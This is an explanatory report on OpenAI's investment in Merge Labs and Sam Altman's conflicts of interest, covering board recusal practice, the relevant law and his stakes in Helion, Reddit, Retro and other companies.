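# OpenAI's investment in Merge Labs and Sam Altman's conflicts of interest

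## The investment and Altman's place on both sides of it

Merge Labs is a research company in the San Francisco area that is developing brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. On 15 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it was joining Merge's seed round, a young company's first large sale of shares to investors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and one of its directors, is also a co-founder and director of Merge.

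*Sam Altman's Merge raises $367m to link brains and computers*, a Bloomberg report by Swetlitz, puts the round at US$252 million (the headline figure is in Australian dollars). An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the investment firm Bain Capital led the round and that OpenAI was the largest investor. The lead investor usually negotiates the price, so an outside firm probably helped set what OpenAI paid. That counts somewhat in the deal's favour, but a lead investor who knows that OpenAI is investing a larger sum is not pricing the company in isolation.

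The size of that cheque remains unknown, as The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs* pointed out. The valuation is also less certain than much of the coverage implies. TechInformed reported a figure of roughly $850 million, which it attributed to Bloomberg and the news site TechCrunch, but according to Swetlitz, Merge did not disclose a valuation. The Financial Times first reported the figure in August 2025, as a target.

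Merge has no product that an outsider could use to check the price. Existing interfaces mostly rely on electrodes, which Elon Musk's Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, implants in brain tissue. Merge wants to use ultrasound, which reaches centimetres into the brain rather than the millimetres electrodes reach, together with proteins that would fuse with neurons and make their activity easier to detect. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, most of this technology does not yet exist in a form that could go into a mainstream medical device. Alex Blania, another co-founder, said that "there's still a lot of scientific risk" and that the work would probably take many years. With so little to measure, a valuation is largely a judgement about people and ideas, so it matters more than usual who makes it.

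### Conflicts of interest, and who controls OpenAI

Someone has a conflict of interest when they owe loyalty to one organisation and have another interest that could sway their decisions for it. A conflict does not necessarily involve wrongdoing. An executive can deal with one by declaring the interest and recusing themselves, which means staying out of the decision. Self-dealing, which is more serious, means using a position of trust in an organisation to benefit oneself through its transactions.

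A related-party transaction is a deal between a company and one of its own directors, executives or large owners, or a business tied to them. OpenAI's investment in Merge is a related-party transaction in this ordinary sense, whether or not Altman owns Merge shares, because he co-founded Merge and sits on its board. Many such deals are sound, but outsiders want to know whether the company would have bought the same thing at the same price from a stranger.

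A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC and appoints its directors. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Altman lost his seat on OpenAI's board when the directors fired him in November 2023. OpenAI announced his return to the board in 2024, after a law firm reviewed the episode.

Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported in April 2026 that Altman earned a salary of $66,000 in 2024 and held no direct equity in OpenAI, which does not rule out small holdings through funds. In September 2024, Fortune (2024) carried a statement from the board's chair, Bret Taylor, who acknowledged talks about giving Altman equity but denied that directors had discussed specific figures or decided anything.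 Days later, Fortune (2024) reported that a 7% stake, possibly worth more than $10 billion, was under consideration.

Readers may soon be able to check the April 2026 account. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported on 8 June that OpenAI had submitted preliminary paperwork for a share offering to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A public version of the filing, called an S-1, would have to disclose what OpenAI's chief executive owns and earns. In *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, Chang (2026) expected the offering to bring closer scrutiny of OpenAI's related-party transactions as well.

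Altman's small salary and lack of shares suggest that he is not drawing much money out of OpenAI itself, but they do not prove that he has nothing to gain from its decisions. If OpenAI overpaid for something, Altman would, on the reported facts, lose little or nothing, whereas a chief executive with a large shareholding would lose money. Andy Harrison, who runs the venture capital firm S32, told Fortune in 2024 that "you'd be concerned if the CEO didn't have aligned interest". Business Today reports that much of Altman's wealth lies in outside ventures.

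### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI devotes most of its short announcement to why the technology matters. It argues that computing improves whenever people get a more direct way to express what they want, and that brain-computer interfaces will give anyone a natural way to interact with AI. Altman had made the same case more bluntly at a press dinner in August 2025, where he said he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond (Buntz, 2025, *Altman’s rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams*). If Merge's devices ever work, OpenAI has an obvious use for them, so the investment has a business case that does not depend on Altman's role.

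Besides investing money, OpenAI promised to "collaborate with Merge Labs on scientific foundation models and other frontier tools". Foundation models are large AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. They could speed up Merge's laboratory work and help its devices interpret weak, noisy brain signals. OpenAI did not say whether Merge will pay for this help or what rights OpenAI gets to the results.

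OpenAI's post lists Altman last among the co-founders, after the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman and the entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, and describes him as taking part "in a personal capacity". OpenAI therefore disclosed the central fact, that he co-founded the company it was funding. It did not mention that he sits on Merge's board or remind readers that he runs OpenAI. It also did not disclose the amount or the price, whether Altman had recused himself, or who had approved the deal. The next section covers how OpenAI's board is supposed to handle recusal and approval.

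Altman sits on Merge's board "in a personal capacity," which an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg means he can stay on even if he stops being OpenAI's chief executive. He does not vote on OpenAI's behalf. OpenAI, Merge's largest investor, has no vote on the board but can appoint an observer, who would ordinarily attend directors' meetings without voting. It had not yet chosen one in January 2026. Merge told Bloomberg that its board consisted of Altman and its four other co-founders. OpenAI lists five other co-founders, so either one of them is not a director or the count is wrong.

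The Financial Times had reported OpenAI's plan to invest in Merge in August 2025, when Merge was seeking $250 million at a valuation of $850 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to invest in Merge Labs for brain-computer interfaces*. Stocktwits' *Musk–Altman Battle Heats Up With OpenAI’s Reported $850M Bet On Neuralink Competitor* adds, from the same report, that the newspaper expected OpenAI's ventures team to provide most of the capital, and that Altman would be a co-founder but would invest none of his own money and might have no part in running the company day to day. Anonymous insiders also told the newspaper that Altman supported the investment. "Supported" could mean anything from brief approval to active lobbying, but it is the only indication of what Altman thought of the deal before OpenAI made it. Recusing himself from the decision would not undo encouragement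 he had given months earlier.

It is also not fully clear which part of OpenAI paid. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) names OpenAI Group PBC as the investor without giving a basis, while the announcement names only "OpenAI". The company itself probably invested, since its spokesperson called OpenAI the largest investor and did not mention a fund. The earlier talk of a "ventures team" might instead suggest the OpenAI Startup Fund, a separate venture fund that carries OpenAI's name. If the company did invest, the risk falls on the business that the Foundation controls rather than on the fund's backers.

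### What Altman has at stake in Merge

Altman reportedly has no money in Merge. Business Today states that he sits on the board but holds no equity, and Oninvest's *Some OpenAI shareholders ponder replacing Altman ahead of IPO*, which summarizes the same Wall Street Journal article, attributes the statement to Altman's spokesman. Merge is private and does not have to publish a list of its shareholders, so the claim rests on the spokesman's word. The claim goes further than the Financial Times report, because founders commonly receive shares without paying for them and can own a good deal of a company without investing in it. The statement that Altman "does not own shares" rules that out for April 2026, but it leaves open whether he has a right to receive shares later, or whether a family member or a fund connected with him holds any.

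Even if he owned no shares, Altman would have to act in Merge's interests as a Merge director and in OpenAI's as an OpenAI director, because directors owe their company a duty of loyalty. Much of the time those interests coincide, since both companies want the research to succeed, but they conflict over terms, where Altman cannot push for the best outcome for both. As a buyer of Merge's shares, OpenAI wants a lower price than Merge does. OpenAI might also want exclusive use of whatever the two develop together, while Merge would do better if it stayed free to work with OpenAI's competitors.

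Altman, Blania and Herbig know one another through Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World identity-verification project. Altman co-founded the company and Blania runs it. According to Core Memory, the three interviewed neuroscientists and decided that no existing approach would achieve what they wanted. The scientific founders came from elsewhere. Norman and Aflalo had co-founded Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit working on ultrasound interfaces, and Core Memory's own writer introduced Norman to Altman around September 2024. If Blania and Herbig hold founders' shares, as would be normal, OpenAI's investment makes Altman's existing business partners richer on paper. That is a weaker interest than owning the shares himself, but a careful board would ask about it.

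Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman and left after disagreements, by which time he had started Neuralink, now a competitor of Merge. *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI* (Bowden, 2026) called the investment "circular" and saw it as furthering the competition between the two men. The Wall Street Journal, as summarized by Oninvest, went further and treated Merge as one of several cases in which Altman had tried to use OpenAI's resources to back rivals to Musk's projects. Rivalry is hard to prove as a motive, and there is evidence of a simpler one, Altman's interest in the subject. ForkLog notes that he wrote at length about the merging of brains and computers in 2017, before Merge existed. He has also invested in Neuralink, according to Swetlitz. If he still holds that stake, his only reported financial interest in this field is in Merge's competitor.

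### What a higher price would be worth to a founder

Together, the investors bought about 30% or about 23% of Merge, depending on what the reported $850 million valuation means. If it is a post-money valuation, which includes the new investment, their $252 million bought 252/850 of the company, or about 30%. If it is the value before the investment, Merge was worth $1,102 million afterwards and they got 252/1,102, or about 23%. OpenAI's own share is an unknown part of that total.

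A purely hypothetical founder who owned 10% of Merge after the round would have a stake worth $85 million at the $850 million post-money valuation. If the investors had instead put in the same $252 million at a post-money valuation of $1.7 billion, they would have received about 15% of the company rather than 30%. Existing shareholders would have kept more of it, and the founder would own about 12%, worth roughly $206 million. Doubling the valuation would therefore more than double the value of the founder's stake, while the investors would get half as large a stake for the same money. The founder's gains would be on paper, and shares in a private company are hard to sell, but a founder can sometimes borrow against them.

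A founder with no shares has nothing at either price.

In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) described the same mechanism in a letter to Altman, saying it wanted to ensure that charitable funds were not used for "artificially increasing the market value of other companies" in which an executive may hold an interest. The letter does not mention Merge. If the spokesman's statement is both accurate and complete, a generous price for Merge did not increase Altman's own wealth, and his remaining conflict is one of duty, friendship and ambition. If he has a right to future shares, the example of the 10% founder fits him better, with the percentage he is due replacing the 10%.

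Merge does not appear to have sold shares at a new price since its $252 million seed round. The company told Bloomberg in January that it had no immediate plans to raise more. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026), which tracks financing across the field from partial public information, still listed the seed round as Merge's only financing when the entry was last reviewed on 25 November 2026.

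## How OpenAI's board is meant to handle Altman's conflicts

OpenAI's current rules on conflicts of interest date from the months after its board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. The directors announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). The directors did not mention his investments. Staff protested, and he was chief executive again five days after his firing.

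Altman's side ventures were linked to his removal only afterwards, mostly by the press. The House Oversight Committee, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote in May 2026 that the directors had known little about Altman's personal investments, and that without disclosure of his startup holdings they could not tell how he might gain from deals he pursued for OpenAI. The committee treats this as the reason they asked him to leave. Business Today, drawing on the same article, reports only that directors were uneasy. This milder account is safer because, although unease about undisclosed holdings is consistent with a complaint about candour, the directors did not give it as a reason at the time.

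Several of the people involved testified under oath in spring 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the judge dismissed after an advisory jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Former directors said they had removed Altman over a pattern of behaviour involving honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Her testimony is about what he told a colleague, not what he told directors about his holdings, but it is relevant because any conflict procedure starts from the executive's own account of what he owns.

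Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023 and the mother of four of Musk's children, testified that a proposed energy deal with Helion, a fusion company in which Altman had invested, was one of the episodes that made her doubt his candour. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, Dworetzky and Harris, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had disclosed their interests in Helion to the board and had not voted. The old board therefore followed the formal steps at least once, but Zilis was still uneasy because she saw the deal as a big bet on unproven technology.

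Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*), and he attributed the episode to misunderstandings. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reported that he also said he doubted candour was the full reason for his dismissal.

### Who owned the OpenAI Startup Fund

Helen Toner, one of the directors who left after Altman's firing, made the most concrete complaint about disclosure. In a 2024 podcast, reported by Quartz, she said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as "an independent board member with no financial interest in the company".

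The OpenAI Startup Fund launched at the end of 2021 with $175 million, some of it from Microsoft, and later held more than $325 million in gross assets, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. OpenAI marketed it as similar to a corporate venture arm, which a company would normally own, but Altman owned the fund and controlled it as general partner. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Removed as Head of OpenAI VC Fund* cites a Reuters report from 1 April 2024 that a securities filing showed his removal. Ian Hathaway, a partner in the fund since 2021, took over.

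OpenAI told the news site Axios that the original structure was a "temporary arrangement" meant to get the fund running quickly, and that Altman had no personal investment or financial interest in it, Quartz reported. Altman testified in 2026 that he was given the position because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and putting anyone else in it would have had bad tax consequences. He added that he never received any money from the fund, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge. The two reasons are compatible, but neither explains why the directors would not have known about the arrangement, which lasted more than two years.

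How the directors learned who owned the fund is less well documented. Rude Vulture, a minor outlet, quotes deposition testimony that one of them, Adam D'Angelo, heard questions about conflicts at a gathering of entrepreneurs and investors and asked the others, and that they learned the answer "in the resulting back-and-forth".

On this evidence, the fund is a case of poor disclosure rather than self-dealing, since nobody has shown that Altman profited from it. But a general partner also influences which startups get money, and Altman had personal stakes in hundreds of startups. He could have gained from those choices without receiving any money from the fund, so a board would want to know who was making them. Altman has also said he has no financial interest in OpenAI, but he confirmed in court that he holds an indirect one through the startup incubator Y Combinator, Bloomberg reported.

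### The WilmerHale review and the new rules

A special committee of OpenAI's reconstituted board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review Altman's firing. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and went through more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long.

WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board had led to the firing. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", which falls short of clearing him, since a board can have decent grounds for dismissing a chief executive without being obliged to. The firm accepted that the directors' November statement accurately gave their reasons,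 a finding that is hard to reconcile with Altman's later doubts.

WilmerHale ruled out several other explanations, including product safety, OpenAI's finances and its statements to investors. The summary does not mention Altman's outside investments. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board as law firm’s review rips*, noted that OpenAI did not explain what caused the loss of trust. When Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, criticized Altman publicly that spring, board chair Bret Taylor and fellow director Larry Summers replied, in Coinlive's paraphrase, that investigators had already examined these matters thoroughly. Without the full report, outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyers looked into the Startup Fund or Altman's holdings.

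Along with the summary, the board announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict of interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and additional committees, but it did not publish the conflict policy. Later in 2024, Taylor told the Wall Street Journal that a "fully independent audit committee" reviewed all potential conflicts of directors and officers and that Altman had consistently followed the rules, Quartz reported. The House Oversight Committee has since asked for the documents.

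A memorandum that OpenAI signed when it restructured in October 2025, released by the California Department of Justice (2025), is better evidence of the present arrangements. OpenAI promised to have "robust" conflict of interest policies and a majority of independent directors on the board of OpenAI Group PBC. It also promised an Audit & Risk Committee made up only of independent directors. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The PBC's board decides who meets that test. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of a change of control or mission, but not of deals with insiders.

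The OpenAI Foundation can remove members of the PBC's board as well as appoint them, a commitment that OpenAI also made to Delaware, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In practice the Foundation is a weak second check, because mostly the same people sit on both boards. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are not also on the PBC's board. One of the two, Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, and there was only one such director when OpenAI invested in Merge.

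Altman also had some influence over who would supervise him. He testified that he agreed to return in 2023 only if the old board left and a new one took over that "would work with me", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But D'Angelo, who was on the board that fired Altman, stayed on.

### What a sound approval involves, and what the law requires

A careful company that wants to invest in a business tied to its chief executive would do roughly the following:

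1. The executive tells the directors about the interest, and about any part he played in starting or shaping the deal.
2. Directors with no stake in the deal, and no close tie to anyone who has one, review it.
3. The executive recuses himself, ideally before the company starts negotiating.
4. Somebody independent of him tests the price and terms.
5. The directors write down what they knew and why they approved.
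6. The company tells outsiders enough for them to judge the result.

Delaware corporation law handles conflicts of interest mainly through disclosure and disinterested review. Section 144, which the state amended in 2025, applies to OpenAI Group PBC today. It covers deals with any other company on whose board a director or officer sits, so it covers an investment in Merge whether or not Altman owns shares. The section does not prohibit such deals, but it protects those that a majority of the disinterested directors, or of the disinterested members of a board committee, approve in good faith and without gross negligence. They must first know the material facts, including the interested person's part in initiating and negotiating the deal. A court will then not undo the deal or award damages against the interested director because of the conflict. An informed vote of disinterested shareholders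 has the same effect. A company that obtains neither can still defend the deal by proving that it was fair.

Charity law protects the Foundation's assets, so the question under it is mostly about money. Federal tax law bans nearly all self-dealing at private foundations, but OpenAI's nonprofit, though now called a foundation, has filed its tax returns as a public charity. Public charities may deal with insiders as long as the insiders do not receive more than they give. An insider who receives more must repay the excess and owes a 25% tax on it. Under Treasury regulations, a price is presumed fair if people without a conflict approved it, relied on data about comparable deals and recorded their reasons at the time, so charities have a strong incentive to check prices and keep minutes.

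California's stricter rule for its own nonprofits defines self-dealing as a transaction in which a director has a material financial interest. The Foundation is a Delaware corporation, and opponents of the restructuring disputed which state's law should govern it, as OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in a letter to California's attorney general. In the October memorandum, the two sides used Delaware law to describe the directors' duties.

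Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires public companies to disclose any transaction above $120,000 in which a director, an executive, a large shareholder or a close relative of one has a material interest. They must give the amounts involved and describe their policy for approving such deals. The rule also applies to an S-1, which must cover transactions from the past three financial years, so OpenAI will have to describe its conflict policy publicly if it goes ahead with a share offering. It had not decided on timing when it submitted its paperwork in June, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. The public cannot see that paperwork because OpenAI submitted it confidentially to the SEC's staff.

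Even a public S-1 might leave Merge out. Under an instruction to Item 404, a person does not have an indirect material interest in a deal if their only connection to the other company is a seat on its board or a stake that, combined with those of other insiders, is less than 10%. If Altman holds no Merge shares and no right to any, OpenAI could argue that it has nothing to report under this item. The federal charity rules would also be hard to apply to him, since he would have received no benefit. Both arguments depend on his spokesman's statement about the shares being accurate.

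### How far recusal goes

Altman told the court in May 2026 that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When Musk's lawyer asked what that meant in practice, Altman said his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported.

Those are the last stages of a deal, so under that definition an executive could still suggest the company, introduce its founders to OpenAI's staff, argue for the strategy that makes the investment look necessary, and take part in early talks. By the time he recuses himself, the directors may have only one proposal and no alternative to compare it with. The staff who prepared it report to him and will still do so after the vote. The House Oversight Committee noted that some OpenAI employees reportedly stayed out of a Slack channel about investing in Helion because they feared their messages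 would end up in court. An analyst with doubts about such a deal would have good reason to keep them vague, and the independent directors would then decide with less information than they realized.

There is a reasonable case for letting a chief executive with a conflict take part in a deal, since he often knows more about it than anyone else in the company and excluding him can leave the board worse informed. Altman testified that OpenAI's directors asked him to join talks with Reddit, in which he held a large stake, because he had the most context. Approval by disinterested directors is the ordinary legal remedy for a conflict. Section 144 of Delaware's corporate law does not require an interested director to keep out of negotiations, only that the directors who approve the deal know what he did. Altman says he met that standard because his conflicts were fully disclosed and he recused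 himself "as appropriate", in The Mendocino Voice's paraphrase.

How reassuring this is depends on what the directors are told. If Altman tells them that a deal was his idea and that he has pressed for it, they can give his enthusiasm less weight and ask someone else to look for alternatives. If he discloses only that he is a co-founder, they may mistake a proposal he initiated for the independent judgement of OpenAI's staff. The 2023 complaint about his candour matters most here, because he is often the only person who could give the directors the missing facts.

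### Checking the Merge investment against each step

| Step | What is publicly known about Merge |
|---|---|
| Disclosure to the directors | They can hardly have missed that Altman co-founded Merge, which the press had reported five months earlier. OpenAI has not said whether he told them what part he played in bringing the deal about. |
| Disinterested review | OpenAI had promised California an all-independent Audit & Risk Committee less than three months earlier. It has not said whether that committee reviewed the deal. |
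| Recusal | Altman testified that he is recused from any related-party transaction, according to Lopatto and Field. That would include Merge, but OpenAI has given no details of when or how he stepped aside. |
| Price and terms | Outside investors, among them Bain Capital, took part in the same round. OpenAI has published neither a valuation nor the terms of its research collaboration with Merge. |
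| Written record | Any minutes are private. |
| Disclosure to outsiders | OpenAI named Altman as a co-founder and left out the amount, the price and the approval. |

According to secondary coverage, OpenAI said that its board reviewed the Merge investment independently. The announcement of 15 January 2026 contains no such statement, and no original source for it has been found. The closest statement on record is Taylor's remark that the audit committee reviews all potential conflicts. He made it in 2024, before the restructuring and more than a year before the deal.

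OpenAI's silence is only weak evidence that the board did not review the deal. Private companies rarely publish how their boards approve investments, and directors who had been through the events of 2023 had strong reasons to handle this one properly. Still, without more disclosure, outsiders must rely on a general assurance about a policy they cannot read. OpenAI could name the committee that approved the deal and say when Altman withdrew, and neither disclosure would reveal commercial information.

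Recusal is harder to apply to the research collaboration than to the share purchase. Buying shares takes one decision, which a committee can make without Altman. Helping Merge with foundation models could take many small decisions over several years, about which researchers to lend, how much computing power to spare and who owns the results. Management, which Altman leads, ordinarily makes such decisions. A recusal limited to the decision to proceed and the final terms would not cover them, so the board would need a standing arrangement for someone who does not answer to Altman to make them. OpenAI has not said that it has one.

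## How the deal compares with OpenAI's dealings with other Altman-linked companies

On 12 May 2026, while Altman was testifying in Musk's lawsuit, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) named all nine and gave the main values as of 31 December 2025. Altman had stakes worth about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which is trying to slow ageing. The others were the chip maker Cerebras, the device maker Humane, the drug developer Formation Bio, the software companies Lattice and Software Applications, and Reddit, whose shares he had sold by then.

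Altman's three largest holdings in companies that dealt with OpenAI come to about $2.6 billion, so the usual description of the total, "more than $2 billion", is on the low side. Forbes put his whole fortune at $4 billion, so well over half of it was probably in such companies.

Merge was not on the list, which is consistent with the spokesman's statement that Altman holds no Merge shares. But this is weak support, because OpenAI announced its investment two weeks after the date of the valuations. A list of companies that had done business with OpenAI by the end of 2025 could have left Merge out even if Altman owned part of it.

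The size of a holding is also a poor guide to how much OpenAI can raise its value. Stripe was worth $65 billion in 2024, according to Quartz, so Altman's $633 million stake would be about 1% of the company at that price. Even a large new customer does little for a business of that size. Helion has no revenue, so a promise from OpenAI can change what investors will pay for its shares. Altman owns roughly a third of Helion, so he receives about a third of any increase in its value.

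### Helion

Helion wants to build power plants that run on nuclear fusion, in which light atoms join and release energy, as they do in the sun. Nobody yet sells electricity made this way. Altman became Helion's chairman in 2015, shortly after recruiting it into Y Combinator. In 2021 he supplied $375 million of a $500 million funding round, GeekWire reported.

Altman testified that in late 2022 he suggested to OpenAI's directors that the company look into a partnership with Helion, and he assured them it was a good deal, Reuters reported. OpenAI and Helion signed a first agreement on future power in 2024. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. He could have both suggested the partnership and been recused from the agreement, because his recusal covered only the last stages of a deal. The agreement committed OpenAI to little. Altman described it as an opportunity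 to buy power later, and OpenAI had bought none by the time he testified.

Altman later suggested that OpenAI put roughly $500 million into a $1 billion funding round for Helion, which was running low on cash and behind on its promises to demonstrate a breakthrough, according to Business Today. The round would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion in January 2025. The value of Altman's third of the company would have risen from $1.7 billion to around $10 billion. OpenAI would have received about 1.4% of Helion.

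Altman had recused himself from the formal decision on whether OpenAI should invest in Helion, but his push for the investment made some employees uneasy. Those who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology would work, and OpenAI declined to invest.

OpenAI did reach another agreement with Helion. On 23 March 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the companies were in advanced talks for Helion to guarantee OpenAI a share of its output, initially 12.5%. They were discussing 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt, and Helion's existing contract with Microsoft is for 50 megawatts, a thousandth of the 2035 figure. Many conditions were still open, including where Helion would build. Business Today later described the result as a right to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035. Altman testified that he knew of a second agreement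 that March but not its details.

A right to buy is a sensible way for OpenAI to deal with an unproven supplier. If Helion fails, OpenAI doesn't have to buy anything, and there is no report that it paid for the right. But the agreement was useful to Helion straight away, because the company cited it to prospective investors. OpenAI therefore helped Helion raise money, and probably helped raise the value of Altman's shares, after refusing to buy any shares itself.

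Altman left Helion's board the day Axios published its report. He said that holding both positions had become untenable as the companies explored working together "at significant scale", according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026). He also said he would recuse himself from any negotiations. Leaving the board ended his duty of loyalty to Helion as a director, but he kept his financial interest in the company. He acknowledged in court that he had spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and had done so while chairing Helion.

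Helion (2026) announced on 4 June that it had raised $465 million at a post-money valuation of $15.5 billion, nearly three times the January 2025 figure. By September it had added $35 million to the round (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*). Altman's stake was now worth at least $4.1 billion, according to 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Despite the article's tone, the number is plausible. It implies that he owned a little over a quarter of Helion, which is consistent with new shares having somewhat diluted his earlier one-third stake.

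Thrive Capital, which led the Helion round, is one of OpenAI's largest backers. OpenAI also took a stake in Thrive Holdings, a company Thrive had set up, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Takes Stake in Thrive Holdings, Adding to Circular Deals* (2025). Thrive had its own reasons to stay on good terms with Altman. Still, investors with less obvious ties to him paid the same price, including Lux Capital and Ford's executive chair, Bill Ford. Investors also had some technical news to consider, since Helion's test machine had run on fusion fuel at more than 150 million degrees Celsius, according to Mathur's *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (2026).

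Even with a friendly lead investor, Helion sold its shares at less than half the price Altman had proposed to OpenAI. If OpenAI had invested $500 million at the proposed $35 billion valuation, its shares would have been worth about $220 million at the June price. This suggests that the employees who objected were protecting the company from a real risk of overpaying. It does not prove that the proposal was unfair, because an OpenAI commitment of that size would have made Helion safer and more valuable.

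Recusal may not be enough to contain this conflict. While SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was finalizing a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman asked it to back Helion too, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal personally. OpenAI's board has no vote on SoftBank's investments, so recusing himself from OpenAI's decisions would not prevent Altman from making such a request. SoftBank may have liked Helion on its merits, but it was being asked for a favour by the head of a company it badly wanted to own part of.

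OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also invested in Helion. The House Oversight Committee, citing court disclosures, noted that he holds a percentage of Altman's family fund. A conflict of interest would therefore remain if Altman stepped aside and Brockman took over.

### Oklo and Rain AI

Oklo is developing small reactors that use nuclear fission, as today's nuclear plants do. Altman became its chairman in 2015, and it went public in May 2024 by merging with AltC, a listed shell company he had helped set up for such a purpose. He stepped down as chairman in April 2025. He and Oklo said this would make it easier for the company to explore partnerships with AI developers, possibly including OpenAI. In *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*, The Next Web wrote that his exit from Helion a year later echoed his departure from Oklo.

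Oklo was not among the nine companies on the trial list, which suggests that no OpenAI deal had followed. If so, Altman left Oklo's board before there was anything to recuse himself from, whereas he stayed on Helion's board for more than a year after the first agreement.

Rain AI, a startup designing chips loosely modelled on the brain, is the oldest case. Wired reported in December 2023 that OpenAI had signed a non-binding letter of intent in 2019, the year Altman became its chief executive, to spend $51 million on Rain's chips once they were available. Altman had personally invested more than $1 million in Rain. Press reports in 2025 described Rain as short of money and looking for a buyer. OpenAI is not known to have bought any of its chips.

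A letter of intent of this kind costs the customer nothing, but a startup with no product can show it to investors as evidence of demand. Helion later used its OpenAI agreement in much the same way. The trial list of nine companies is not a complete record of Altman's conflicts. It omits Rain, either because whoever drew it up did not count an unfulfilled letter as business or because Altman no longer had a holding worth listing.

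### Retro Biosciences

MIT Technology Review reported in 2023 that Altman had provided the $180 million that Retro Biosciences started with. OpenAI later worked with Retro on GPT-4b micro, a model trained to redesign proteins. Retro wanted better versions of the Yamanaka factors, proteins that can turn ordinary adult cells back into stem cells. In August 2025, OpenAI published laboratory results in which cells treated with the redesigned proteins expressed certain stem-cell markers at more than 50 times the usual level.

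According to MIT Technology Review, Retro approached OpenAI about the project, and OpenAI said that Altman was not directly involved. That is better than if Altman had proposed the project himself, but his funding of Retro already connected the two companies.

Retro is the closest precedent for the research side of the Merge deal, in which OpenAI promised to collaborate on scientific models. In both cases OpenAI contributed expertise and computing power, which have no obvious market price, to a young biology company linked to its chief executive. The results with Retro suggest that such work can have scientific value for both OpenAI and its partner. But Altman's Retro shares were worth $258 million at the end of 2025, and nobody outside the two companies can say how much of that value came from the collaboration.

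### Reddit, Cerebras and Stoke Space

Altman personally helped negotiate OpenAI's May 2024 agreement to use Reddit's content, which GeekWire valued at $200 million. His Reddit holdings had been worth more than $600 million when the company went public two months earlier. Quartz reported that Reddit's shares rose 13% on news of the deal, which would have added about $80 million to a holding of that size. Molo called this an "obvious conflict". Altman replied that the deal grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, that other people were in the room with him and that the board approved the final terms. He described this as "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". Recusal usually means staying out of the negotiations, which Altman did not do, but the board knew about his stake and chose to send him.

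Altman's stake in Cerebras, by contrast, was small relative to OpenAI's deal with the company. OpenAI agreed to a computing deal worth $10 billion, while his stake was worth $3.2 million. Even if the stake has since grown more than sixfold, as 新智元 reports, it is worth about $20 million, which is small compared with his other holdings. OpenAI was also looking for alternatives to Nvidia's chips, so it is hard to believe that it made the deal because of his stake.

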